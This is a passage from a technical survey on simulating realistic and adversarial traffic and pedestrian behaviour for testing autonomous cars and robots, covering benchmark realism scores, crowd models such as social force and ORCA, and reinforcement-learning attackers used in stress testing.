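TrafficBots beats SUMO on both eight-second measures, but its performance degrades sharply over a minute as its errors build up. SMART degrades much less, though in one scene, about 50 seconds in, its left-turning cars fail to give way to oncoming traffic and several of them collide. SUMO's off-road rate is low partly because its cars travel along predefined lanes. Montali and colleagues note that a model can reach zero collisions by keeping everyone stationary, so a low collision rate doesn't prove that a model is realistic either.

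The third column is a displacement error, the distance between simulated and recorded positions. It is a common measure for models that predict motion, but a poor guide to how they drive. At a junction where a driver may turn left or go straight on, a simulated car that makes the other choice ends up many metres off but can still be realistic. In the 2023 challenge, MVTE got a higher realism score than MTR+++, even though its average displacement error was 3.9 m and that of MTR+++ was 2.1 m. The error of the closest rollout is somewhat more informative. Montali and colleagues found that models with a lower closest-rollout error tend to score higher on realism, although the two rankings still disagree.

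### What a high score leaves out

For a tester, the largest omission is that nobody puts an unfamiliar car into the traffic to see how the others respond, as a feedback test does. The rules require one model for the Waymo car and a separate one for everyone else, so that engineers could later replace the first with new driving software. But entrants simulate both and upload the finished paths. Montali and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest trying submissions with driving software that the entrants do not control.

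The score also doesn't measure timing. Because the histogram pools all the time steps, a car that brakes three seconds late can fill the same bins as one that brakes on time, though the delay may cause the car behind to crash. Repeated collisions within a rollout don't affect the score either. When Cornelisse added a collision at every step of one rollout, the score barely moved, whereas one collision in each of the 32 rollouts cut it from 0.82 to 0.57.

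Errors in the recordings also make the scores less reliable. In 5,000 random scenes, Cornelisse found a collision in 4.2% of the recorded paths and a departure from the road in 16.3%. The collisions are almost certainly labelling errors, in which the boxes drawn around two vehicles overlap. A hypothetical policy that copied the recordings exactly, but without any of these events, scored only 0.72. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a scene in which sensor noise makes a real car appear to hit the edge of the road, and a model that avoids the edge gets a lower score than one that does not. A naturalistic testing policy should reproduce human mistakes, but many of the apparent mistakes in this data never happened.

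A simulated driver can therefore score higher and still drive worse. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares SMART with policies that learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves. SMART scored 0.755, compared with about 0.725 for the best of the others, but it collided more often and completed fewer of its trips.

### Counting every abnormal event

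The benchmark scores only some of the agents it simulates, mostly those with long, reliable recordings. In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) instead counted abnormal events among all moving agents in a random 2% of the validation scenes (about 880). They counted the same events in the recordings. A signal violation here means running a red light or standing still at a green one.

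| Traffic | Scenes with a collision | Moving agents that collide | Scenes with a signal violation | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 5.2% | 0.56% | 20.7% | – |
| SMART | 15.1% | 3.13% | 38.8% | 0.763 |
| CAT-K | 15.7% | 3.41% | 36.5% | 0.765 |
| CAT-K with CRAFT | 10.8% | 2.46% | 26.6% | 0.719 |

The 5.2% figure for the recordings themselves suggests how much of this is labelling error. Even so, an agent in CAT-K traffic is six times as likely to collide as one in the recordings. After subtracting the recordings' share, CAT-K has a collision in about one scene in ten. If a scene has ten moving vehicles averaging 10 m/s, they cover a combined 0.8 km in eight seconds, which works out to roughly one collision every 8 km. Real drivers at the Ann Arbor roundabout used to train NeuralNDE crash about once in 8,300 km. The places differ and the assumptions are loose, but the gap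 is about a thousandfold, so CAT-K's crash rate would still be much too high even if the estimate were far off. Crash rates from such traffic need correcting before they can be used to estimate real-world rates.

Wang and colleagues trace part of the problem to gaps in the recorded data, because a car's sensors miss whatever is too far away or hidden behind other vehicles. When a driver brakes for a hidden obstacle, the recording shows someone braking for no apparent reason, and the model learns to do the same. *AutoWorld* addresses a related gap by giving the model laser-scanner data as well as the labelled boxes.

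CRAFT, the method in the last row, leaves the traffic model unchanged and adds a second network that rates each possible movement before the car makes it. Movements that look likely to end badly become less probable. In one example, a car simulated with CAT-K copies a recorded car that was slowing down, and ends up stopped in the middle of an empty road. With CRAFT, the car drives on. The stopped car scores 0.612 on the benchmark, and the moving one scores 0.510.

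CRAFT reduced collisions, but its second network had learned from automatic labels for much the same events that Wang and colleagues then counted. CRAFT also increased the distance between the closest rollout and the real path from 2.0 to 3.3 m. A filter of this kind cannot distinguish a model's errors from human ones. If it removed every collision, the traffic would be as unsuitable for estimating a failure rate as traffic with too many collisions.

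### Why eight seconds cannot give a crash rate

The test set contains about 100 hours of scenes. With ten moving vehicles per scene, as before, that is roughly 36,000 km (22,000 miles) of combined driving. If real drivers crash once in 300,000 miles, the expected number of real crashes in the test set is 0.07. The 32 rollouts of each scene give some 700,000 simulated miles, enough for two or three crashes at the real rate, but there are probably no real crashes in the test set to compare them with.

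A wrong crash rate would barely change a model's leaderboard score. If a car's real chance of a collision in eight seconds is 1 in 100,000 and a model makes it 1 in 10,000, the collision feature falls by 0.00009. Because that feature has a weight of 25%, the overall score falls by about 0.00002, which is less than a tenth of the standard error. A tester who relied on this model would overestimate the crash rate tenfold.

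Failing to reproduce other rare behaviour also barely lowers a model's average score. Suppose real drivers make a certain kind of sudden cut-in in one scene out of 1,000, and a model never produces it. Even if the model scored zero in all of those scenes, its average would drop by only 0.0008. In practice it would drop much less, because most features of most agents would still look normal. Montali and colleagues say that the Waymo data contain few such events. They also note that some entrants deliberately filtered out collisions, which they think trims the tail of the distribution, since some real drivers are distracted.

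### Checking against crashes and near misses

Police records cover years of traffic, so they can include real crashes that short recordings lack. The tester picks a site or region, estimates from traffic counts how far people drive there, and divides reported crashes by that distance. The simulation then has to run long enough to produce a similar number of crashes. If the overall rates agree, the tester can compare the types of crash, their locations and the speeds.

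The precision of a comparison between simulated and real crash rates depends on the number of real crashes. A count of n events has a random error of about √n, so 100 crashes fix the rate to within about 20% (at 95% confidence), and 25 crashes to within about 40%. A type of crash that occurred three times in five years gives almost no basis for comparison. Police reports also miss many minor collisions, so a simulator that matches them exactly will have too few low-speed bumps.

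Near misses are far more common than crashes and allow a finer check. The important comparison is how quickly they become rarer as they become more severe. Suppose real traffic has 200 encounters per 1,000 km with a time to collision below one second, and 20 below half a second. A simulator that produces 200 and 60 matches the first figure but has three times as many encounters below half a second as real traffic, even though its average time to collision might match exactly.

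A model also has to be checked against data that were not used to build or calibrate it. NeuralNDE's match on near misses meets this condition, but its calibrated crash rate does not. A model calibrated to crash reports could be tested against crashes from a later year or another town.

A model that accurately reproduces near misses, in which somebody reacted in time, may still be poor at representing a driver looking at a phone. Many crashes happen because nobody reacted in time, so there is reason to check the model against crashes as well.

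### Do people drive differently around an autonomous car?

The comparison so far has been between simulated and recorded drivers, but the Michigan recordings contain no reactions to autonomous cars. A driver who recognises one might follow it more closely, cut in because it is sure to brake, or provoke it to see what it does. Others might keep their distance.

Waymo's recordings, by contrast, were made by an autonomous vehicle with conspicuous sensors, so the data include any special treatment it received from nearby drivers. If a model's input does not identify the Waymo, the model may apply that treatment to all the traffic. The Sim Agents score cannot detect this effect because there is no version of each scene with an ordinary car in the Waymo's place.

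If an autonomous car stays two seconds behind the car in front, where most people stay one, more drivers will cut in because there is more room. A naturalistic policy can handle this because its probabilities P(u|s) already depend on the gap. The policy goes wrong only if drivers act differently in the same situation, for instance by taking a gap in front of an autonomous car that they would refuse in front of a person. More recordings of human-only traffic would not correct that error.

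A small change in behaviour can have a large effect on a test. Suppose a tested autonomous car brakes at 6 m/s² from 20 m/s, and the driver behind reacts after one second and brakes equally hard. Suppose also that people normally leave a gap of 24 m, but only 18 m behind an autonomous car (both figures are invented). The driver would stop with 4 m to spare at the normal gap, but would hit the car at about 18 km/h at the shorter one. Simulated drivers fitted to human-only traffic would leave the normal gap and stop safely, so engineers might conclude that hard braking has no downside.

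To test whether people follow a car differently when they recognise it as autonomous, an experiment could use one car that repeats the same speed profile, with its sensors and markings visible in some runs and hidden in others. Any difference in how people follow it would then come from recognition. Comparing the gaps behind autonomous and ordinary cars on the street would not isolate this effect, because autonomous cars may also accelerate and brake more smoothly, which can change the gap even if the follower does not know the car is autonomous. The result could also change over time, as people in a city get used to driverless cars and learn how the cars respond to aggressive driving.

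A tester can check how much the failure rate depends on the assumption that people drive the same way around an autonomous car as around other human drivers. One way is to shorten the gaps that simulated drivers leave behind the tested car by 10%, then 20%, then 30%, and estimate the failure rate each time. If the rate barely changes, recordings of traffic without autonomous cars are probably good enough for that test. If it doubles at 10%, the tester needs data on how people in that city behave around the car before quoting a rate.

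## How is a realistic crowd simulated around a robot?

Simulated pedestrians, like simulated drivers, need a testing policy, but there is much less data to build one from. A pedestrian can turn in any direction, stop without warning or walk up to the robot out of curiosity, and the public recordings of people near robots amount to only hours. Most crowd simulators therefore still use one of two hand-written rules, based on either forces or shared avoidance, though some newer models learn from recordings.

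### Walking as a balance of forces

Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics* (1995), treat a walker as if forces were pushing them about. The forces are not physical. They stand for the walker's motives, such as getting somewhere and keeping away from strangers, and they add up to an acceleration:

a = (v₀e − v)/τ + repulsion from people + repulsion from walls + attractions + random variation

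The first term pulls the walker back towards the velocity they want. Here v is the current velocity, v₀ the desired speed, e the direction of the next point on the route, and τ the time the walker takes to correct a deviation. Helbing and Molnár set τ to 0.5 s and drew the desired speeds from a bell curve around 1.34 m/s. Attractions draw people towards friends or shop windows and fade with time. The random term determines the outcome when two options are equally good, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right.

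Repulsion falls off exponentially with distance. From a person who is standing still at a distance d, it is

repulsion = (V/σ) × exp(−d/σ)

with V = 2.1 m²/s² and σ = 0.3 m. Walls repel in the same way but over a shorter range, and anyone outside the walker's 200-degree field of view has half the effect.

Suppose a robot is parked in a walker's path and the simulator treats it as another pedestrian. The last column gives the speed at which the force driving the walker forward equals the repulsion from the robot.

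| Distance between centres | Repulsion | Balancing speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.01 m/s² | 1.34 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.25 m/s² | 1.22 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 1.32 m/s² | 0.68 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 2.58 m/s² | 0.05 m/s |

This walker hardly reacts until the last metre. A moving robot affects the walker from much farther away, because the model replaces d with a measure based on an ellipse that stretches from the robot's current position to where it will be in two seconds. A robot 2.2 m away and heading straight for the walker at 1 m/s repels them with an acceleration of 1.4 m/s², while a stationary robot at that distance has almost no effect.

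When Helbing and Molnár tested the model on crowds, simulated walkers heading in opposite directions formed lanes, about four on a walkway 10 m wide, and groups at a narrow door took turns to pass through. Real crowds do both, and the model had no rule for either. This is good evidence that the model is realistic for crowds as a whole, but a robot interacts with individuals. Pérez-Higueras, Otero and colleagues (2023) argue in *HuNavSim* that such models lose realism at close range because every agent behaves identically. Car-following formulas have a similar weakness.

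The bottom row of the table shows another weakness, because two adult bodies would already overlap at 0.3 m between centres. Helbing and Molnár knew that a hard core around each person would be more realistic, but left it out because their simulated walkers always kept far enough apart. Walkers may not be able to keep that distance when a robot pushes into the crowd.

### Sharing the work of avoidance

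The other common rule is Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA), which works with velocities instead of forces. For each neighbour, a walker checks whether the two will collide within a few seconds if neither changes velocity. If so, the rule finds the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent the collision, and the walker makes half of that change, assuming the neighbour will make the other half. Each neighbour rules out some velocities, and the walker picks the remaining velocity closest to the one they wanted.

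If a walker and a robot are 4 m apart and heading straight for each other at 1 m/s each, their relative velocity has to change by 0.3 m/s to keep their centres at least 0.6 m apart. Almost all of that change is sideways, and each should make half of it by veering sideways at about 0.15 m/s.

If the robot keeps straight on, the walker's first adjustment is only half of the change needed. But the walker recalculates several times a second and makes half of the remaining change each time, so after four rounds it has made about 94% of the full change. An ORCA crowd therefore tends to get out of the way of a robot that never gives way, as long as there is room.

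*Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026) describes a variant called AVOCADO, which drops the fixed half share and instead estimates how much each neighbour is cooperating from the way they move. Its designers meant it for steering robots, but the same idea could give a simulated crowd some people who yield and some who don't.

### Learning from recorded walkers

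The simplest way to use recordings is to replay them, but, as in traffic, the recorded people cannot react to the robot. The usual source is ETH-UCY, a set of five recordings of pedestrians filmed from above with no robot present. *HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides it into test scenes with 5 to 22 people each, 7.3 on average.

Four public datasets do include a robot. Wojcikiewicz, Billard and Paez-Granados (2026), in *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots*, compared them:

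| Dataset | Place | Robot | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdBot | Lausanne, pedestrian zones | Standing mobility device with a rider | No hand-checked tracks of pedestrians |
| SCAND | Austin, around a university campus | Four-legged Spot and wheeled Jackal | No hand-checked tracks of pedestrians |
| JRDB | Stanford, university campus | Wheeled JackRabbot | About one hour, robot mostly stationary |
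| SiT | Seoul, streets and hallways | Wheeled Husky | About 15 minutes |

None of these robots is a humanoid. The crowds stayed below about 0.9 people per square metre, so the data don't include crowds as dense as those on a packed station platform.

Learned models are designed to keep the realism of recordings while letting simulated people react. In one approach, called trajectory diffusion, the software adds random noise to a recorded path during training, and a network learns to recover the original using the noisy version, the walker's recent movements, the neighbours' movements and a map. In simulation, the network starts from pure noise and refines it step by step into a plausible path. Different noise gives different paths, so the same walker may pass on the left in one run and on the right in the next.

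Ordinary walking is a weak test of such models, just as ordinary driving is a weak test of traffic models. Wojcikiewicz and colleagues point out that assuming everyone keeps their current speed and direction does well on prediction benchmarks.

### HuNavSim: people with different reactions

HuNavSim, the open-source simulator built by Pérez-Higueras and colleagues, keeps the social force model but gives each pedestrian one of six reactions to the robot:

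- *Regular* walkers treat it as another pedestrian.
- *Impassive* walkers treat it as an obstacle.
- *Surprised* walkers stop and look at it.
- *Curious* walkers approach slowly and lose interest after 30 seconds.
- *Scared* walkers feel an extra repulsive force and slow down.
- *Threatening* walkers keep stepping in front of the robot for 40 seconds.

Pérez-Higueras and colleagues tested three navigation programs in a room with one regular, one curious and one threatening person. DWB heads for the goal and has no special rules about people. SCL adds a penalty for being near them, and SFW predicts their movements with the social force model. The last column gives the share of time the robot spent in the threatening person's intimate zone, conventionally the area within 0.45 m of a person.

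| Program | Closest to regular person | Closest to curious person | Closest to threatening person | Time in threatening person's intimate zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWB | 0.96 m | 0.77 m | 0.21 m | 53% |
| SCL | 1.07 m | 0.80 m | 0.20 m | 45% |
| SFW | 1.05 m | 0.75 m | 0.15 m | 58% |

The choice of person matters far more here than the choice of program. SFW, the most elaborate of the three programs, came closest to the threatening person. It tends to stop the robot when somebody is near, which is considerate to a passer-by but lets a person who wants to block the robot walk right up to it.

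HuNavSim's crowds are more varied than a plain social force crowd. However, the tester decides how many people of each kind to include, and HuNavSim provides no real-world frequencies, so the crowds are not a naturalistic test. The threatening walker follows a fixed script, so it is not fully adversarial like pedestrians trained to cause collisions.

### NavIsaacLab: walkers with bodies

In most simulators, a pedestrian is a moving point with an animated figure drawn on top. *NavIsaacLab* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives each pedestrian a physically simulated body with 24 powered joints. A diffusion model plans the path up to five seconds ahead, and a second network moves the joints to follow that path. The second network was trained on 2,848 clips of recorded human movement and rewarded for staying on the path and for movements that a third network could not distinguish from the recordings.

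Xia and colleagues tested what the learned paths contribute by replacing the diffusion model with a social force model and keeping the pedestrians' bodies the same. They ran both versions in eight scenes with 3 to 15 pedestrians.

| Outcome for the simulated pedestrians | Social force paths | Diffusion paths |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 74.2% | 88.7% |
| Fall | 5.0% | 1.1% |
| Collision with a wall or object | 3.7% | 2.4% |
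| Collision with another agent | 17.2% | 7.8% |

The learned paths are clearly easier for a body to follow. The walkers also adopted about 90% of the pose types in the recordings, compared with about a third for the animated people that come with Nvidia's Isaac Sim software. These figures measure how reliably the walkers move around and how natural their movement is, not whether they respond to a robot as people do. A pedestrian who collides with another agent 8% of the time is far clumsier than a real one, so a tester has to separate accidents the robot causes from those the crowd would have had anyway.

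The benchmark tests robots in 30 lifelike indoor scenes, each with a clear route from start to goal, and measures safety, efficiency and social compliance. The robot gets simulated camera images instead of the exact position of every person, so the benchmark also tests its perception. Xia and colleagues trained a navigation program this way and ran it unchanged on a wheeled robot in a school corridor and a crowded lobby. They list support for humanoid and four-legged robots as future work.

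Simulating pedestrians' bodies is slow. One high-end graphics card computed 175 pedestrian steps per second with 64 pedestrians and no robot. At that speed, five million runs, the number Yan and colleagues used for each kind of motorway traffic, would take about a month, even with one pedestrian and only 100 steps per run.

### The same robot in two crowds

Zhu and colleagues tested five navigation methods in two versions of the same scenes. In one, the pedestrians followed ORCA and reacted to the robot. In the other, they replayed their recorded paths and ignored it. The scenes came from ETH-UCY and an artificial dataset with two opposing streams of people. Each method ran 500 times per dataset in each version. A run failed if the robot hit someone or took more than three times as long as a straight trip would.

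HiCrowd is the team's own method. Its learned policy looks for a group of people going roughly the robot's way and picks a point for the robot to follow, and a short-range planner steers towards that point. "Planner only" is the same planner aimed straight at the goal. SARL and CrowdAttn are learned methods, and in the last row the robot itself uses ORCA.

| Method | Success, reacting crowd (ETH-UCY) | Success, replayed crowd (ETH-UCY) | Collisions, replayed crowd (ETH-UCY) | Success, reacting crowd (artificial) | Success, replayed crowd (artificial) |
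|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiCrowd | 100% | 88% | 12% | 100% | 99% |
| Planner only | 98% | 76% | 9% | 100% | 91% |
| CrowdAttn | 100% | 55% | 44% | 96% | 85% |
| SARL | 78% | 24% | 71% | 85% | 45% |
| ORCA | 77% | 61% | 26% | 97% | 75% |

No method hit anyone on either dataset when the crowd reacted to the robot. SARL hit someone in 71% of the ETH-UCY runs with replayed crowds, so the reacting crowds were preventing the collisions. CrowdAttn tied for first with reacting crowds but ranked fourth with replayed ones. In one run with a reacting crowd, it drove into an oncoming stream of people and forced groups to split up around it, which the collision rate does not measure.

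Replay errs in the other direction. It adds false collisions, as it does in traffic, and can also make a cautious robot freeze. The *freezing robot problem* occurs when a robot cannot find a path it considers safe. Suppose a robot 0.5 m wide approaches a 1.6 m gap between two walkers. If it allows for each walker drifting towards the gap at 0.3 m/s, it forecasts a gap of only 0.4 m after two seconds, so it stops. Real walkers would probably make room, but the forecast doesn't account for that.

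On ETH-UCY, the planner-only robot was motionless 1.0% of the time when the simulated people reacted to it and 5.6% of the time when recorded movements were replayed. The share of its runs that ran out of time rose from 2% to 15%. SARL's motionless time fell from 5.1% to 1.4%, probably because most of its replayed runs ended in a collision before it could get stuck.

Real people may approach or block a robot, which makes its job harder than if they ignored it, so its success rate among them could be lower than either of the two rates.

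Density also has a large effect, even with the same crowd model. In *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations*, Bao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested several methods among social force pedestrians in a simulated office lobby. When they doubled the density from 0.1 to 0.2 people per square metre, the success rate fell from 92% to 75% for DWA, a standard obstacle-avoidance method, from 85% to 67% for a variant of SARL, and from 95% to 91% for their own method. Each figure comes from 75 runs, so the two larger drops are unlikely to be due to chance, but the smallest could be.

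### How people behave near real robots

Field studies can show which of these crowds is most realistic. Wojcikiewicz and colleagues measured how much room people leave around a robot compared with other people. In the SCAND dataset, where the robots moved at about 1.5 m/s, people kept up to 0.23 m more distance from the robot in sparse crowds and 0.05 m more in dense ones. In CrowdBot the difference was 0.06 to 0.10 m, and around JRDB's mostly stationary robot it was small and inconsistent. Within CrowdBot, people left more room when the robot moved faster, about 0.2 m more in sparse crowds and 0.1 m more in dense ones at 1 m/s than at 0.5 m/s. The walkers' own speed made much less difference. The datasets also differ in the robot's appearance and surroundings, so the robot's speed may not explain all of the differences between them.

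People turned, braked and sped up around robots almost exactly as they did around each other. Treating the robot as another pedestrian therefore gets the abruptness of people's movements about right but leaves too little space. A tester could correct a social force model by strengthening the robot's repulsion. To move the same repulsion 0.23 m further out, V has to be about 2.2 times as large, while for 0.05 m a factor of 1.2 is enough. (This is a rough guide, since in a dense crowd the other walkers already push people back towards the robot.)

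Averages like these leave out people who never notice the robot. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a street study, most passers-by did not notice the robot for much of the deployment. In *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) followed delivery robots for a week in each of two districts of Seoul. In the busier district, people hurried along looking straight ahead, many of them on the phone, and often avoided the knee-high robots only at the last moment. In both districts, people nearly always gave way to the robots, so ORCA's assumption that both sides share the avoidance equally did not hold.

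In the quieter district, people stopped to watch, and some opened the food compartments of parked robots. Pedestrians also touched the robots freely and fiddled with their antennas.

In *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (2015), Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues observed children in a shopping mall who persistently blocked a robot and sometimes kicked or punched it. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, this happened mainly when children were in groups with no adults nearby. The team built a statistical model that estimates the risk of abuse from how long the encounter has lasted, how crowded the place is, and whether people taller or shorter than 1.4 m are around. With the model, the robot could move towards adults before trouble started, and abuse became less frequent in the real mall. The model is an unusual example of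 a naturalistic policy that includes hostile behaviour, because it was based on observation. A realistic simulated crowd for a shopping mall should include people who attack robots, at about the rate seen in real malls.

For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed cleaning robots at a European airport and found that a robot's sudden halt could make passers-by halt too, unsure whether to go or wait. Freezing can spread through a real crowd, whereas ORCA walkers steer around a stopped robot.

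| Behaviour near robots | Where researchers saw it | Crowd models that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving extra room | Lausanne, Austin | Social forces with stronger repulsion from the robot; HuNavSim's scared walkers |
| Not noticing the robot | Seoul, street study | Replay, but for everyone at once |
| Stopping to look | Seoul | HuNavSim's surprised and curious walkers |
| Blocking its way | Shopping mall | HuNavSim's threatening walkers |
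| Touching, opening or hitting it | Seoul, shopping mall | None of those described here |
| Halting because the robot halted | European airport | None of those described here |

### Twenty trips across a museum

Trials in real crowds don't require choosing a crowd model, but they are small. Zhu and colleagues moved HiCrowd from simulation to a wheeled robot in a science museum without retraining it. On a busy holiday, the robot crossed a wide hall 20 times at up to 1 m/s, often with about ten people to get around. They saw no collisions or freezing.

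Twenty museum trips without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 14%. HiCrowd failed in 12% of the ETH-UCY runs with replayed pedestrians and in none of the runs with reacting pedestrians, so the museum result is consistent with either simulation. For safety, the robot drove itself only while a supervisor held a handle on top of it, so visitors may have made room for the supervisor rather than the robot. Bao and colleagues ran their robot without retraining in a subway station, along 109 m of a shopping mall, and in an outdoor gym where people kept blocking its path. They describe successful avoidance in all three places but give no failure rate.

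## How is a testing policy made deliberately dangerous?

HuNavSim's threatening walker follows a script to block a robot. A script covers only the attacks its programmer thought of, and it doesn't change once the robot can counter them. Aggressive testing policies usually come from a search instead. The tester defines success for the attacker, usually a collision with the tested robot, and an algorithm looks for actions that lead to it. The methods differ mainly in what else they require, because an attacker rewarded only for collisions soon stops behaving like a person.

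### Rewarding collisions

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The policy acts in a simulator, a formula gives every step a score called the reward, and the algorithm changes the policy so that it collects more. Hao, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors*, put one attacking car into simulated traffic and rewarded it at each step with

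R_adv = (d₀ − d)/d₀ + c

d₀ is the starting distance to the tested car, and d is the current distance. The term c is +1 if the attacker hits the tested car, −1 if it hits anyone else, and 0 otherwise. An attacker that starts 40 m away earns 0.5 per step at 20 m and 0.75 at 10 m. Without the distance term, most early runs would score zero and the algorithm would have little to learn from.

Training repeats this loop:

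1. The simulator picks an attacker at random and makes a nearby car the tested car.
2. The attacker's neural network reads the tested car's relative position, speed and steering. It returns a bell curve for its own acceleration and another for its steering, and the simulator draws an action from them.
3. Every car moves one step. The simulator calculates the reward and stores it with the state and the action.
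4. Working through the stored steps in batches of 2,048, the algorithm makes actions that earned more than expected more probable and the others less probable. Hao and colleagues chose proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which discourages changing an action's probability by more than 20% in one update.
5. The next run begins, for up to 500 training episodes.

With this reward alone, the attacker learned to hit the tested car in 62.8% of runs. It accelerated at up to 10.6 m/s², enough to take a car from standstill to 100 km/h in 2.6 seconds. Its steering commands reached 194 degrees, whereas the front wheels of an ordinary car turn about 40. In some collisions, two cars hit each other rear to rear.

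### Looking for the most probable accident

*Adaptive stress testing* (AST) looks for the most probable way to reach a failure. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to a prototype system that keeps aircraft from colliding. Lee also describes a version that looks for situations in which one system fails and another does not, which lets engineers compare a new software release with the old one. In the notation used so far, the problem as Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, define it is to

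maximise P(s(0), u(0), …, s(t), u(t)) subject to s(t) ∈ E

where E is the set of failure states. Reinforcement learning can solve this if the reward has three cases:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run has reached a failure | 0 |
| Time has run out without a failure | −α − β × (distance still separating the two) |
| Any other step | log P(u) |

The constant α is very large, often 10,000, and the optional β term draws the attacker towards the robot early in training. The logarithm of a probability is zero for an event that is certain and more negative the rarer the event, so log P(u) penalises unlikely behaviour. Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, the penalties for a whole run add up to the logarithm of its natural probability, leaving aside any randomness the tester does not control.

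Suppose a pedestrian stands at the kerb as a car approaches, and two four-step paths end in a collision. In the first, the pedestrian walks normally except for one sudden dash. In the second, they hurry a little at every step. The probabilities in this example are invented, and β is zero.

| Path | Probability of each action | Probability of the path | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dash, collision | 0.6, 0.6, 0.001, 0.6 | 0.00022 | −8.4 |
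| Hurries throughout, collision | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.00010 | −9.2 |
| Walks normally, no collision | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.13 | −10,002 |

AST gives the dash a higher reward than the hurried walk because the dash is twice as probable overall, even though it contains the rarest single action. A reward based only on collisions would be the same for both.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer point out that once the search has found the most probable failure, every other failing path is at most as probable. This limits the probability of any single path, but not the overall failure rate. A hundred different paths with a probability of 0.0001 each add up to a 1% chance of failure. The search can also settle on a path that is more probable than similar paths but not the most probable overall, in which case the limit is wrong even for single paths.

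In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) tried the method on a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 40 km/h. The search controlled one or two pedestrians and the errors in the car's sensors, so it could combine a quick step with a bad measurement. The car's software ignored anyone not yet in the road, and the search used this flaw to produce collisions with people who moved quickly off the kerb. The team already knew about the flaw, so finding it was a fair check that the search can detect one.

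The plausibility of such an accident depends entirely on the model that supplies P(u). In this experiment the model was a bell curve centred on walking straight ahead at a steady speed, with widths that the team set by hand. The reward also replaced log P(u) with a substitute, −log(1 + M), where M measures how many standard deviations an action lies from normal. The substitute penalises extreme actions much less than the bell curve would, since the curve's penalty is M²/2. For an action ten standard deviations from normal, the penalty is 2.4 instead of 50. For four actions of one standard deviation each, the total penalty is 2.8 instead of 2. A search guided by the substitute would therefore choose one extremely improbable action over four slightly unusual ones.

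### Keeping the attacker close to human behaviour

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2022) present *SafeBench*, a test platform with 2,352 dangerous driving scenes. They note that adversarial searches sometimes produce driving that breaks traffic rules or the laws of physics, and they added generators that treat such rules as constraints. These constraints exclude impossible driving but still allow driving that no person would choose.

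Hao and colleagues went further and compared the attacker with recorded drivers. They first trained a model of ordinary driving on recordings from a Californian motorway and, separately, from an urban junction. Like NeuralNDE, this model learned partly by trying to fool a second network. They then trained the attacker with an extra reward for resembling this human model:

R = R_adv + 0.02 × R_nat, with R_nat = (25 − KL)/25

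KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the attacker's action probabilities are from the human model's in the same state. If they match, KL is zero and the attacker gets the full bonus. The bonus factor is 0.8 when KL is 5, and zero when KL is 25 or more. The motorway results below include ordinary simulated traffic for comparison.

| | Attack reward only | With human model | Ordinary traffic |
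|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the attacker hits the tested car | 62.8% | 42.2% | – |
| Runs in which it hits another vehicle | 9.1% | 5.8% | – |
| Attacker's acceleration (m/s²) | −6.7 to 10.6 | −4.9 to 6.3 | −3.1 to 2.1 |
| Attacker's steering commands | −194° to 180° | −94° to 91° | −42° to 41° |

The human model cut the collision rate by a third and removed the strangest kinds of collision, such as rear to rear. The attacker drove more naturally than before, but it still accelerated three times as hard as ordinary traffic and gave steering commands that no real car could carry out. The average naturalness reward rose from 0.25 to 0.81, while the attack reward fell from 0.64 to 0.46. Hao and colleagues tried only two weights, 0 and 0.02, so their results don't show whether a weight of 0.05 would give realistic driving or an attacker that no longer attacks.

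Finding out would mean training a new attacker for every weight. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) avoids this with a method called SAGE. It fine-tunes two versions of one model, the first towards aggression and the second towards realism, and mixes their parameters θ when the test runs:

θ = λ × θ_aggressive + (1 − λ) × θ_realistic

With λ at 0.25, each parameter lies a quarter of the way from its realistic value to its aggressive one. The tester can change λ between runs without retraining. SAGE also treats physical feasibility as a hard requirement during training, so the model does not learn to give up feasibility for a more effective attack. However, an equal mix of the parameters may not produce behaviour that is half as aggressive, so a tester still has to measure the collision rate and realism at each setting.

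### Adjusting the intensity

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, built an attacker called ExamPPO whose aggression depends on a single angle α between 0 and 90 degrees:

r = sin α × r_adv + cos α × r_eff + penalties and collision term

The attack reward r_adv increases when the attacker stays close to the tested car, slows it down, brakes hard near it or blocks its way. The efficiency reward r_eff increases when the attacker makes progress along the road. At α = 9 degrees the attacker mostly tries to make progress, and at 81 degrees it mostly obstructs the tested car. The network receives α as an input, so one trained policy covers every level of aggression.

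Guo and colleagues ran the attacker at a junction without traffic lights against three kinds of tested car: one that follows rules, one trained with PPO, and a PPO car with a memory of past moments. The last three columns show the share of runs that ended in a collision.

| α | Weight on attack | Weight on own progress | Rule-based car | PPO car | PPO car with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9° | 0.16 | 0.99 | 2% | 0% | 30% |
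| 27° | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 28% | 44% | 32% |
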